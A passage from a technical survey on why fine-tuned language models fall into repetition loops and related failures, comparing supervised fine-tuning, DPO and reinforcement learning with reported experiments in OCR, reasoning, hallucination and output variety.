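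Fine-tuning can remove many more of these loops with a slightly different loss. Lee and colleagues removed a quarter of the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca while also training it to match the original model's probabilities. With the usual distillation loss, 7.3% of its sampled continuations looped, but they were only 100 tokens long, so the figure is not comparable with the table above.

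They then tried a loss called FOCUS, which gives more weight to tokens that the original model is confident about. It aims to stop the smaller model from giving probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the original, since these can lead the text into a loop. The loop rate fell to 1.7%. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, it fell from 1.1% to 0.1%.

FOCUS is computed one token at a time on the same examples and never uses a looping completion, so its effect is evidence against the idea that a token-by-token loss can do little about loops. It also slightly raised the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on real text, from 21.7 to 22.3. A developer selecting models by perplexity would therefore have chosen the model trained without FOCUS, even though it looped four times as often.

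### More passes over fewer examples

The clearest evidence that ordinary SFT can repair a failure of the whole completion comes from an experiment on reasoning models that did not finish their answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training once on many worked solutions with training many times on a few. They started from base models without instruction tuning and used only the standard likelihood loss.

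They held the number of weight updates constant. With one example per update, 51,200 updates allow one pass (epoch) over 51,200 examples or 32 passes over 1,600. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass and used it for every run, which if anything favoured the single pass. They then tested the models on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 30,000 tokens.

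Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32. Its average accuracy rose from 17% to 39%. The researchers give a more detailed breakdown for GPQA:

| Passes | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

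Accuracy tripled because the model finished three times as many answers. When it finished, it was right about as often after one pass as after 16. The first row may overstate the single-pass model's accuracy, since the questions it finished were probably easier than average. But its low score came mainly from answers that never ended.

Training on wrong solutions worked about as well as training on right ones. Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA after 16 passes over solutions with incorrect final answers, compared with 23.4% after 16 passes over correct ones. The wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could make them more useful in other ways. Still, the result would be surprising if the model were mainly learning science or mathematics, and much less so if it were learning to finish long solutions.

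The experiment measured the termination rate, the share of answers that end on their own before the token limit, rather than the loop rate. An unfinished answer may repeat the same text or keep trying new approaches. Unfinished answers were probably not just long solutions that needed more room, because no training example exceeded 10,000 tokens and the limit was three times that. Many of them may have been loops, but the termination rate doesn't show how many.

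It is also unclear why repeating the training examples helped. The model did not get more practice at stopping, since each example has one end token and runs with the same budget contained the same number of examples. It also got worse at predicting new solutions. With more passes, the loss on the training examples approached zero while the loss on held-out examples rose. The model became more confident, which would normally be expected to make loops more likely, as lowering the temperature does. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure teaches the convention of ending a long solution, but they leave the explanation as an open problem.

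Validation loss was a bad guide to when to stop training here. A developer who stopped when it began to rise would have kept a model that left most of its answers unfinished. The researchers recommend watching how often the model's top prediction matches the next token in the training examples. Accuracy on new problems stopped improving at about the point where this match rate reached 100%, when the model had memorized its examples.

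More passes help only up to a point. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. Each setting was trained only once, but the first several passes helped all three base models on all three sets of questions. Cardoso and colleagues made three or four passes over their OCR pages, and it would be easy to test whether more passes over fewer pages would reduce their loops. The result might well be different, because OCR answers are much shorter than worked solutions.

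### A repair that later training can undo

Developers often fine-tune a reasoning model again for another purpose. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether a model is more fragile under this further fine-tuning if it has seen the same solutions many times. Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the test problems, and trained two copies with the same number of updates. One copy trained on 579 of the base model's own correct solutions, about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both then solved about 95%.

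Sheikh next gave both copies one pass of SFT on 8,544 everyday instructions. The copy that had seen each solution once still solved 94.8% of the problems, while the other copy's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0%. It fell to 59.3% after a shorter round at three times the learning rate. The damaged models often stopped after a few lines or got stuck in loops, but Sheikh's accuracy figures do not separate the two failures.

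A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time, and it kept its accuracy. Repeating the same text, rather than having few problems, caused the damage. The later SFT used the same loss and instructions for every copy, so its effect on reasoning depended on the model's earlier training. A loop rate measured after one round of SFT may change after the next.

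Five updates on new worked solutions, 160 examples in all, restored almost all the lost accuracy. So did 20 updates on ordinary chat prompts with answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. The model had kept its mathematical ability but lost the habit of reasoning through to an answer, and ordinary SFT was enough to restore that habit. In a gentler version of the later training, Sheikh prevented the damage by filling 6.25% of each batch with old solutions.

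## Other failures the loss does not name: format, invented facts and lost variety

Training with a likelihood loss had damaged a reasoning habit, and Sheikh restored it by training with the same loss on 160 examples that showed the habit. The OCR results make it doubtful that examples of the right behaviour can repair every failure the loss has no term for. Those models learned from transcriptions that presumably never looped, yet some of them looped more often afterwards. Researchers have also measured how SFT affects answer format, invented facts and the variety of a model's output.

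### Answers in the wrong format

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned four models to reason in Greek and asked for each answer to end with a fixed line beginning "The answer is". The table shows the share of answers to Greek questions that lacked this line before and after SFT.

| Model | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.3% → 18.2% | 0.5% → 22.9% | 0.2% → 46.3% |
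| Gpt-OSS-20B | 2.4% → 34.9% | 5.2% → 83.5% | 0.7% → 77.4% |
| NemotronH-30B | 8.3% → 1.7% | 6.2% → 1.8% | 6.6% → 39.9% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1.4% → 16.1% | 1.9% → 14.7% | 4.4% → 5.3% |

SFT raised the share of Qwen's answers that lacked the line from almost zero to 24.1% overall. The model could still do the mathematics, since 95.8% of the answers that included the line were right, compared with 96.0% before SFT.

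The training data had two halves of about 59,000 examples each. The first contained questions with written-out reasoning. The second contained ordinary instructions, dialogue and question answering without reasoning, included to keep the model able to answer directly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the missing "The answer is" line to the second half, based on 15 versions of Qwen they trained during the project. The nine versions trained on the reasoning half and then on both halves left out the line in 33% to 40% of answers. Five of the six trained only on the reasoning half left it out in 2% to 12%. Ordinary conversations rarely end with "The answer is", so the second half probably taught the models to finish in other ways.

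The second half cannot be the only cause, because the sixth model never saw it and still left out the line in 41% of answers. That model was the outlier among the three runs that differed only in their random seed. The order of training also affects which faults appear. When the researchers mixed both halves from the start, the model left out the line in only 12% of answers, but it skipped the reasoning altogether in 23.6% of cases where the prompt asked for it.

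Better examples greatly reduced this failure in Gpt-OSS, which had left out the requested line in 70% of its Greek answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained it again with the same loss, on the same mix plus 2% short examples that ended with the line, and the rate fell to 26%. They trained each version only once, but the drop of 44 percentage points exceeds the widest gap they had seen between seeds, 38 points in Qwen.

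For Qwen, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and a program rewarded it for a correct result, for including the line and for finishing before the length limit. They also trained a control model with random rewards, because earlier researchers had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models.

| Model | Answers without the line | Answers leaking into the reasoning channel |
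|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 24.1% | 3.5% |
| After random rewards | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| After checked rewards | 2.5% | 0.0% |

The reasoning channel is reserved for working through the problem, so an answer that leaks into it is in the wrong place. All the models in the table started from the same SFT model, so differences between SFT runs cannot explain the results. Two further models with extra reward terms also improved, to 5.6% and 2.8% of answers without the line. Together, these results are strong evidence that the rewards caused the repair. It is less clear whether Qwen needed reinforcement learning, since the researchers do not report trying the 2% of extra examples on it.

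The reward has no term for leaks. They may have disappeared because an answer in the reasoning channel leaves no answer line where the program checks for one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that SFT probably could not have removed the leaks completely, because it never shows the model a wrong output. But good examples were apparently enough for their own NemotronH model, which leaked in 0.0% of answers after SFT alone, compared with 11.3% for an earlier version with different training data.

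SFT also made Qwen stop following requests to reason in English. The original model reasoned in English whenever the prompt told it to, but after SFT in which the reasoning was always in Greek, it did so for none of 1,000 Greek questions. Adding English versions of the same problems, with English reasoning, to the training data raised compliance to 44.8%, and reinforcement learning with a reward for following such requests raised it to 53.9%. But the same English examples left both Nemotron models at 0%.

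### True answers that teach a model to invent

A model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. SFT can make this worse even if every training answer is true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with Google's language model PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt and at two temperatures. If it never answered correctly, they classified the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned it on sets of 6,142 questions and tested it on others.

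The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 25.8% after 50 passes, when it had memorised the whole training set. On test facts it had reliably known before, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. When the model was trained instead on facts it had known less reliably, overall accuracy stayed at about 43% throughout.

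Stopping training early therefore avoids most of the damage. By contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes helped with long reasoning. A developer who wants a model both to finish its reasoning and to stay accurate may have to compromise on the number of passes, or repeat only examples that contain no new facts.

Training on an unknown fact may teach the model to guess, because the example shows it a confident answer to a question it can't answer. Alternatively, the new facts may overwrite old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with made-up facts about made-up places. Names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made the model forget facts about real places, and the damage grew with the number of new facts. Random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no damage, even with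 a million new facts. If the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

This is good evidence for overwriting, but it doesn't rule out guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model could answer before, so they would not notice if it guessed more often on those it could not.

The researchers prevented most of the forgetting by adding a term to the loss. The term penalises the model for moving away from the next-token probabilities it had after one pass over the known facts, and it works token by token, like the likelihood loss. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary SFT on a mix of known and unknown facts reduced accuracy on other known facts from a peak of 93% to 78%. With the added term, accuracy dropped by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

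Ordinary instruction data does less harm. After the same model was fine-tuned on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With the extra term, it rose to 85.2%. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) warns that even a small amount of new knowledge can be harmful if all the training facts of one type are new, and that the harm extends to unrelated questions.

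### Examples that match what the model knows

Developers can also remove facts the model doesn't know from the training examples. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know* with 3,468 conversations and a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters. They split each answer into claims, asked the model five questions about each claim and sampled two replies to each question. They kept a claim if the replies to at least two questions supported it and the replies to no more than two contradicted it. Another model then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

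When the fine-tuned models were asked for biographies of 500 people, Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims after this training, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT. The model became more reliable mainly by making fewer claims. The percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

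A second experiment shows that the content of the training answers affects when a model refuses. Becker and colleagues made three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, that differed only in which factual claims the answers kept.

| Share of the claims that the model already knew | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
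| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The answers in its training set contained only facts it knew, so it could learn that refusals go with missing knowledge. In the other two sets, the answers also contained facts the model did not know, which would have hidden this pattern. The results for 50% and 0% are almost the same, so removing only half of the unknown claims may have very little effect. The answers in the first set were also somewhat longer, which could explain part of the difference.

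Training the model on its own answers did not help, although it seems an easier way to stay within the model's knowledge. Afterwards, 34.0% of the claims in its biographies were supported, slightly fewer than after ordinary SFT. A base model also invents facts, and these became part of the training data.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

A more direct approach is to include examples of abstaining in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the questions were about facts unknown to the model and changed the answers to those questions to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Training past that point no longer made its answers less accurate.

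Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of SFT with reinforcement learning in *KARL*, a paper named after their own method. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions that people had typed into Google.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt allows declining | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
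| SFT with "I don't know" for uncertain questions | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, wrong answers score below declining | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

After ordinary SFT, the model never declined to answer, which is unsurprising because every example gave an answer. SFT with examples of declining cut wrong answers by two thirds, but it also cut right answers by more than a third. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers also left the model never declining. KARL rewards declining only if none of the model's sampled answers to a question is right, and it reduced wrong answers about as much as SFT with examples of declining did, without losing right ones.

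SFT also made the model decline far too often on a different kind of test, multiple-choice science questions. The original model got 81.7% of them right and almost never declined. After SFT with "I don't know" examples, the model declined 87.8% of the questions, including many that the original model had answered correctly, and got only 10.3% right.

This may be because some hallucinations are harder for a model to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that some invented answers produce similar internal states. After SFT on 1,000 refusals for such cases, a Llama model refused 82% of new ones. Other invented answers draw on something the model has learned about the subject and produce more varied internal states. Refusals for these carried over poorly to new questions. Even correct examples may therefore not be enough if the model cannot identify which situation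 it is in, as with the small models in Pipis and colleagues' puzzle that could not identify which path to take.

### Less varied output

Variety is harder to show in an example. A request for a story has many good answers, but a training set usually contains only one. The model can lower its loss by making that story more probable and all the others less probable. With enough similar requests, the differences between their answers should teach the model to vary its stories, but fine-tuning sets are often small.

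In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested models from several families and found that their output became less varied after SFT. They suggest this may happen because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning examples and forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining.

Their remedy, TOFU, changes the loss in two ways. First, it computes the loss from probabilities at a temperature below 1, which exaggerates the model's confidence during training. After "So long and thanks for", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. If "all" is the correct token, the ordinary loss pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − 0.44, or 0.56, while the new loss pushes it up in proportion to 1 − 0.59, or 0.41. The weaker push keeps the model from reaching the extreme confidence that ordinary SFT encourages.

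TOFU also gives more weight to tokens that the model finds difficult. If p is the probability of the correct token, the weight is

g = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p

where γ controls how strongly the weights differ. With γ = 1, a token that already has a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.10, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets about 1.10. Rare patterns thus have more influence on training. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that TOFU made output more varied while keeping its quality high. It works on single tokens and uses the same examples as ordinary SFT, so at least part of the lost variety comes from the way the loss weights them.

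Less variety after SFT is not always a fault. If the new examples are more uniform than the pretraining text, a model that learned them perfectly would also write more uniformly. Checking whether SFT misses variety that the examples contain therefore requires comparing the model's output with those examples. Rosmine did this in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026), after fine-tuning Qwen models on 185,000 human-written web texts. The table shows how often two oddities occur in the human texts and in the SFT model's output.

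| Text | Three sentences in a row with the same first word | Any non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT model, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.45% |

The human texts demonstrated the right behaviour on both counts, but the model did not reproduce it at any temperature. At a temperature of 1, its sentence openings were about as varied as in human writing, so by this measure SFT had taught the right amount of variety and the lower temperature removed it. Similarly, greedy decoding turned a correct probability of restating a step into an endless loop.

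The stray characters reflect a real but very small error in the model's probabilities at each token. In a 1,000-token text, a 36.45% chance of at least one stray character means about one stray character per 2,200 tokens. Removing them all would lower the loss by about 0.45 nats for the whole text, or 0.00045 per token. Lowering the temperature suppresses these unlikely tokens, but it also makes the sentences more alike.

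Rosmine's method, Distribution Fine Tuning, came closer to human writing, with 18.6% of texts repeating sentence openings and 8.1% containing stray characters. Rosmine offers to train other people's models with the algorithm but keeps it proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell which change in training produced the improvement. The Qwen models had already been through other post-training before this SFT, which may account for some of their habits.

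## Training against whole failed completions

Ordinary SFT trains a model only on good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning also train it on bad completions, and loop rates then fell much further than they had under SFT in most cases where developers measured them.

### The likelihood loss with a minus sign

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A language model should earn a high reward, but it pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model after SFT. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. The researchers turned this formula around, so that the probabilities of the two models define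 the reward and developers don't need a separate model to predict it. For a prompt x with a chosen completion c and a rejected completion r, the difference in reward is β times the margin

m = log [P(c | x) / P_ref(c | x)] − log [P(r | x) / P_ref(r | x)]

and the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(βm)

where P_ref is the reference model's probability and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as m grows. Training usually starts with the model equal to the reference, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

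The gradient tells the training program how to change the weights:

∇L = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇log P(c | x) − ∇log P(r | x)]

As in SFT, log P(c | x) is a sum over the completion's tokens, so DPO pushes the chosen completion's tokens up just as SFT would. The sum for the rejected completion has a minus sign, so DPO pushes its tokens down. Unlike SFT, DPO also multiplies these pushes by σ(−βm), a single number for each pair that scales the push on every token in the pair by the same proportion.

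Suppose a model reads a page correctly up to some point, then gives the first token of a repeat, the onset token, a probability of 0.3. If it enters the loop, it gives each of the next 2,000 tokens a probability of 0.999. Given the correct text before it, the whole loop has a probability of 0.3 × 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 4%.

A token's log-probability rises with its score (logit) at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Ignoring factors shared by all tokens, DPO therefore pushes the onset token's score down with a strength of 0.7 and each loop token's score down with a strength of 0.001. The pushes on the 2,000 loop tokens add up to about 2.0. Because these tokens occur in almost identical contexts, the pushes probably change many of the same weights in the same direction.

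SFT also pushes the onset token down if the reference transcription reaches the same point and continues differently, but only with a strength of 0.3, the token's probability. It doesn't push on the 2,000 later tokens. If the chosen completion in a DPO pair diverges from the rejected one at the onset token, it adds this 0.3 to the 0.7 from the rejected completion, for a total of 1. The correctly read text before that point appears in both completions, so its terms cancel.

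The DPO loss can fall substantially without any change in the onset token's probability. Suppose training lowers the probability of each loop token from 0.999 to 0.984 and changes nothing else. The log-probability of the loop falls by about 30. With β at 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the shared factor drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, so this pair has little further influence. A sampled loop would now last about 60 tokens on average, but a greedy one would never end, because the loop token is still the most probable at every step. In a real network, training would probably change the onset token's probability as well, but developers who use greedy decoding should measure loops under greedy decoding.

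Lowering the probability of bad text can also cause loops. Rafailov and colleagues tested a simpler method that raises log P(c | x) and lowers log P(r | x) without DPO's shared factor. When they asked the resulting model to summarise a Reddit post, it wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over, even at a temperature of 1. They blame the unlimited lowering of log P(r | x). A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the probability of rejected text that is already very improbable, and this can damage the model's other predictions. In DPO, the shared factor shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, which makes the updates smaller.

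### How Dharma-AI built its pairs

Cardoso and colleagues ran four of their best fine-tuned models on 23,726 pages and added each page's reference transcription, which gave them five candidates per page. A large Qwen model scored each candidate from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and adherence to the required fields. They also tried a Gemma model as a judge, but dropped its scores after comparing the two judges' scores by hand.

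Five candidates make ten pairs per page, or 237,260 in all. The researchers discarded every pair in which both candidates had an average score below 800, because neither was good enough to learn from. They required a gap of at least 400 points if the better candidate scored between 800 and 900, and at least 200 points if it scored 900 or more. This left 49,170 pairs. The researchers deliberately kept looping outputs as rejected examples, unless the same output was the chosen one in another pair.

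Most of the pairs probably contained no loop. If the four models looped on about 1.5% of the pages, they produced roughly 1,400 looping outputs. Each output could appear in at most four pairs, so no more than about 12% of the pairs would contain a loop. The other pairs taught the models to prefer better transcriptions over worse ones.

Dharma-AI describes the rejected examples as a model's own failures, but all five models appear to have been trained on the same pool. The gemma model had by far the lowest score after full fine-tuning, so it was presumably not among the four that generated the candidates. If so, it looped less often after training against other models' loops.

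The table compares each fully fine-tuned model before and after DPO. The p-values again come from Fisher's exact test on the page counts.

| Model | Loop rate, SFT | Loop rate, SFT and DPO | Looping pages | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 16.13% | 4.03% | 80 → 20 | below 0.001 | 0.640 → 0.654 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 1.61% | 0.20% | 8 → 1 | 0.04 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.23% | 1.41% | 16 → 7 | 0.09 | 0.819 → 0.793 |
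| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.61% | 1.01% | 8 → 5 | 0.58 | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.01% | 0.40% or 0.60% | 5 → 2 or 3 | 0.45 or 0.73 | 0.928 → 0.927 |

Cardoso and colleagues give two figures for olmOCR after DPO, 0.40% in their main results and 0.60% in their comparison of SFT with DPO. The difference is one page. Dharma-AI's advertised average reduction of 59.4% uses the higher figure.

Only the drops in looping for gemma and Nanonets are larger than chance would easily explain, and the Nanonets drop would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five models. The evidence is stronger for the four models other than gemma combined. They looped on 37 pages before DPO and on 15 or 16 afterwards, which gives a p-value of about 0.005 if each model's pages count as a separate sample. That figure is again rough, but DPO probably did reduce loops in more than one model.

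The reduction in looping apparently lowered extraction quality for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although Dharma-AI writes that it did not. The model's score fell from 0.819 to 0.793 even though nine fewer pages looped. If looping pages score about zero, the average on the remaining pages fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

Gemma may also have got worse on some pages, even though its overall score rose. After DPO, 60 fewer pages looped, but the sum of its scores over all 496 pages rose by only about 7, or 0.12 for each page that no longer looped. Before DPO, it had averaged about 0.76 on pages without loops. Either it transcribed the pages that stopped looping very badly or it got worse on the others. The pages that stopped looping may well have been the hardest ones, so page-level scores would be needed to tell which happened.

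Dharma-AI also argues that Qwen2.5-VL-3B could not have returned to its original loop rate of 0.60% without losing its new skill. The Nanonets result makes this doubtful, because that model started from the same Qwen model, yet after DPO it scored 0.921 and looped on only one page.

The experiment lacks a control that continued SFT on the chosen answers alone. The DPO stage made three to five passes over 49,170 pairs at 32 pairs per update, which added between 4,600 and 7,700 updates to the roughly 3,000 of full SFT. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra training or from the choice of better answers. This is plausible because Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning models finished far more of their answers after repeated passes of ordinary SFT. A second useful control would be DPO on the same pairs with the looping ones removed, to test whether looping examples are needed at all.

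The researchers also chose the final DPO settings partly by benchmark performance, although they write elsewhere that they did not use the benchmark for model selection. If they compared several runs on the same 496 pages, the best run may have looked better than it would on new pages. This could matter for differences of three or seven pages, but would hardly matter for gemma's difference of 60 pages.

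### Liquid AI's loop rates at each stage

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a post from January 2026 about a small reasoning model for phones, has something most reports lack, a loop rate after every stage of training:

| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Midtraining | 15.74% |
| SFT | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, probably already included worked reasoning here. SFT on more reasoning examples then hardly changed the loop rate. The small drop could be chance unless the company tested at least 17,000 completions at each stage. The company doesn't report how many it tested, and it describes the test set only as representative prompts.

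For each DPO prompt, the SFT model generated five completions by sampling and one by greedy decoding. Another model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen completion. If any of the six looped, a looping one became the rejected completion, whatever its score. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring one became the rejected completion.

This method selects for loops much more strongly than Dharma-AI's does. If each completion had a 15% chance of looping, independently of the others, 62% of the prompts would yield at least one loop. The real share was probably lower, because loops cluster on hard prompts, but much of the data must still have consisted of a loop paired with a good answer. The rejected text also came from the model in training, so its loops were the kinds this model was prone to. DPO cut the loop rate by 71%.

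The company then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty on repeated n-grams early in this stage, and the loop rate fell by another 92%. The penalty may explain much of the drop, but the model was also learning to solve problems and follow instructions, and a model that can find the next step should be less likely to repeat the last one. Liquid AI also repeatedly merged the weights of different versions, and 25 checkpoints contributed to the final model. Without a run that left out the penalty, we can't tell how much each of these changes contributed.

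The SFT result is more informative than Dharma-AI's in one respect, because it compares the same model before and after SFT at a loop rate high enough to measure well. But as in Dharma-AI's work, the DPO comparison lacks a run that used the extra updates for more SFT. Three independent teams, including the *Jais 3* developers, have now seen large falls in looping after preference training, in OCR, reasoning and Arabic chat. Preference training is therefore a sensible first thing to try, even though the cause of the falls is uncertain.

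### Rewards for finishing the page

Reinforcement learning can score completions individually, so it doesn't need pairs. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several completions of the same prompt and a program scores each one. The advantage of a completion is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in the completion in proportion to its advantage. As in DPO, the judgment applies to the whole completion, but the update is a weighted sum over tokens.

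Suppose a model transcribes one page 28 times and gets a reward of 1 for 27 of the transcriptions and 0 for one that loops. Each good transcription has an advantage of 0.19 and the loop has an advantage of −5.2, so training strongly discourages the loop. At a loop rate of 1%, about a quarter of groups of 28 transcriptions would contain at least one loop if loops were independent. At 0.1%, fewer than 3% would, so fewer groups provide a training signal against loops as loops become rarer.

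Developers of OCR models can check many properties of a transcription automatically and train the model on the results, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate 2,186 difficult pages as web pages, so that the correct text and layout were known exactly. From these they generated 30,381 tests, such as whether a phrase appears or whether one table cell is next to another. The OCR model wrote 28 transcriptions of each page, and the main reward for each was the share of tests it passed. The standard tests also check for long repeated n-grams, and the model gets a separate reward for finishing its output with the end token.

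The model's score on the team's English-language benchmark rose from 78.5 to 82.4, but Poznanski and colleagues do not report how often it looped before and after training. As a safeguard, their software still retries at a higher temperature whenever the model fails to stop, starting at 0.1 and going up to 0.8. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests on Portuguese documents, olmOCR-2-7B looped on 1.41% of pages before any further training, so rewards for stopping had not eliminated loops there.

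Changing the output format also helped. The first olmOCR model wrote its answers in JSON, which puts text inside quotation marks and braces that the model has to close. With YAML, a simpler format, the software needed far fewer retries, and Poznanski and colleagues had seen more loops with JSON. They suspect that the model can stop more easily when it doesn't have to keep track of open quotation marks. Dharma-AI's models write JSON, so trying a different format might be an easy experiment for them too.

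In *LightOnOCR*, Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026) measured loops before and after reinforcement learning. To prevent loops, they had already removed repetitive transcriptions from their collection of 43 million training pages and added blank pages with empty answers, so the model would learn to write nothing when there was nothing to read. The model still looped on 1.14% of its outputs. For reinforcement learning, they used the olmOCR 2 rewards and added a penalty for repetitive text and a check that the output ends properly. The loop rate fell to 0.50%, and the average benchmark score rose from 81.8 to 83.2.

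Taghadouini and colleagues transcribed each of the benchmark's 1,403 pages three times, and it is unclear whether these percentages cover all three transcriptions. With one transcription per page, they would correspond to 16 loops before and 7 after, a difference with a p-value of about 0.09. The counts would be 48 and 21 if all three were included, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

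The loop detector also resembles the reward. Repetitive text compresses well, so the detector flags an output if zlib compresses it to less than 13% of its original size, and the training penalty also uses compression. A model could learn to write loops with enough variation to escape both. A separate detector, or a count of outputs that reach the length limit, would test for this. The training also lowered the score on one kind of page, old scans, from 47.0 to 42.2.

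Other OCR developers treat a loop as a complete failure. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) gives zero reward to any output that exceeds its task's length limit or ends in a short unit repeated many times in a row. In *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026), the reward is a product of three numbers, one of which is zero if the output is degenerate or cut off. Such an output therefore gets zero reward, however good the rest of the transcription is.

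These penalties must be paired with a reward for content, because the easiest way to avoid a loop is to write very little. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) says that its developers tested their reward on invented answers before training and found that an empty answer would have received a quarter of the total score, because one rule gave a middling score whenever there was nothing to compare. They changed that score to zero.

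Several of these teams give reasons for their choice that are close to Dharma-AI's conjecture. Taghadouini and colleagues list loops among the failures that are hard to fix with supervised learning alone. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, argues that many errors in tables, formulas and long pages are easier to check in the finished output than to express through a next-token loss. This is a good reason to check finished outputs, since a program can recognise a loop without knowing the correct transcription. But a developer could use the same program to select completions for SFT, so ease of checking is not by itself a reason to prefer a particular loss.

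Reinforcement learning does not always reduce loops, since a short round of it hardly changed Phi-4-reasoning's loop rate.

### How averaging can protect a long loop

A reward can correctly identify a loop as bad and still have little effect on it, depending on how the training program averages over tokens. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, makes this argument about GRPO. Leaving out details that limit the size of each update, the two methods maximise

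GRPO: (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ aᵢₜ

DAPO: (1/ΣᵢTᵢ) · Σᵢ Σₜ aᵢₜ

where G is the number of completions, Tᵢ is the length of completion i, and aᵢₜ is the contribution of its token t. GRPO first averages within each completion, so every completion has the same total weight. DAPO averages over all tokens together, so every token has the same weight.

Suppose a model writes 15 normal completions of 1,000 tokens and one loop of 16,000. Under GRPO, the loop has one sixteenth of the total weight, and each of its tokens has one sixteenth the weight of a token in a normal completion. Under DAPO, the loop has 52% of the total weight.

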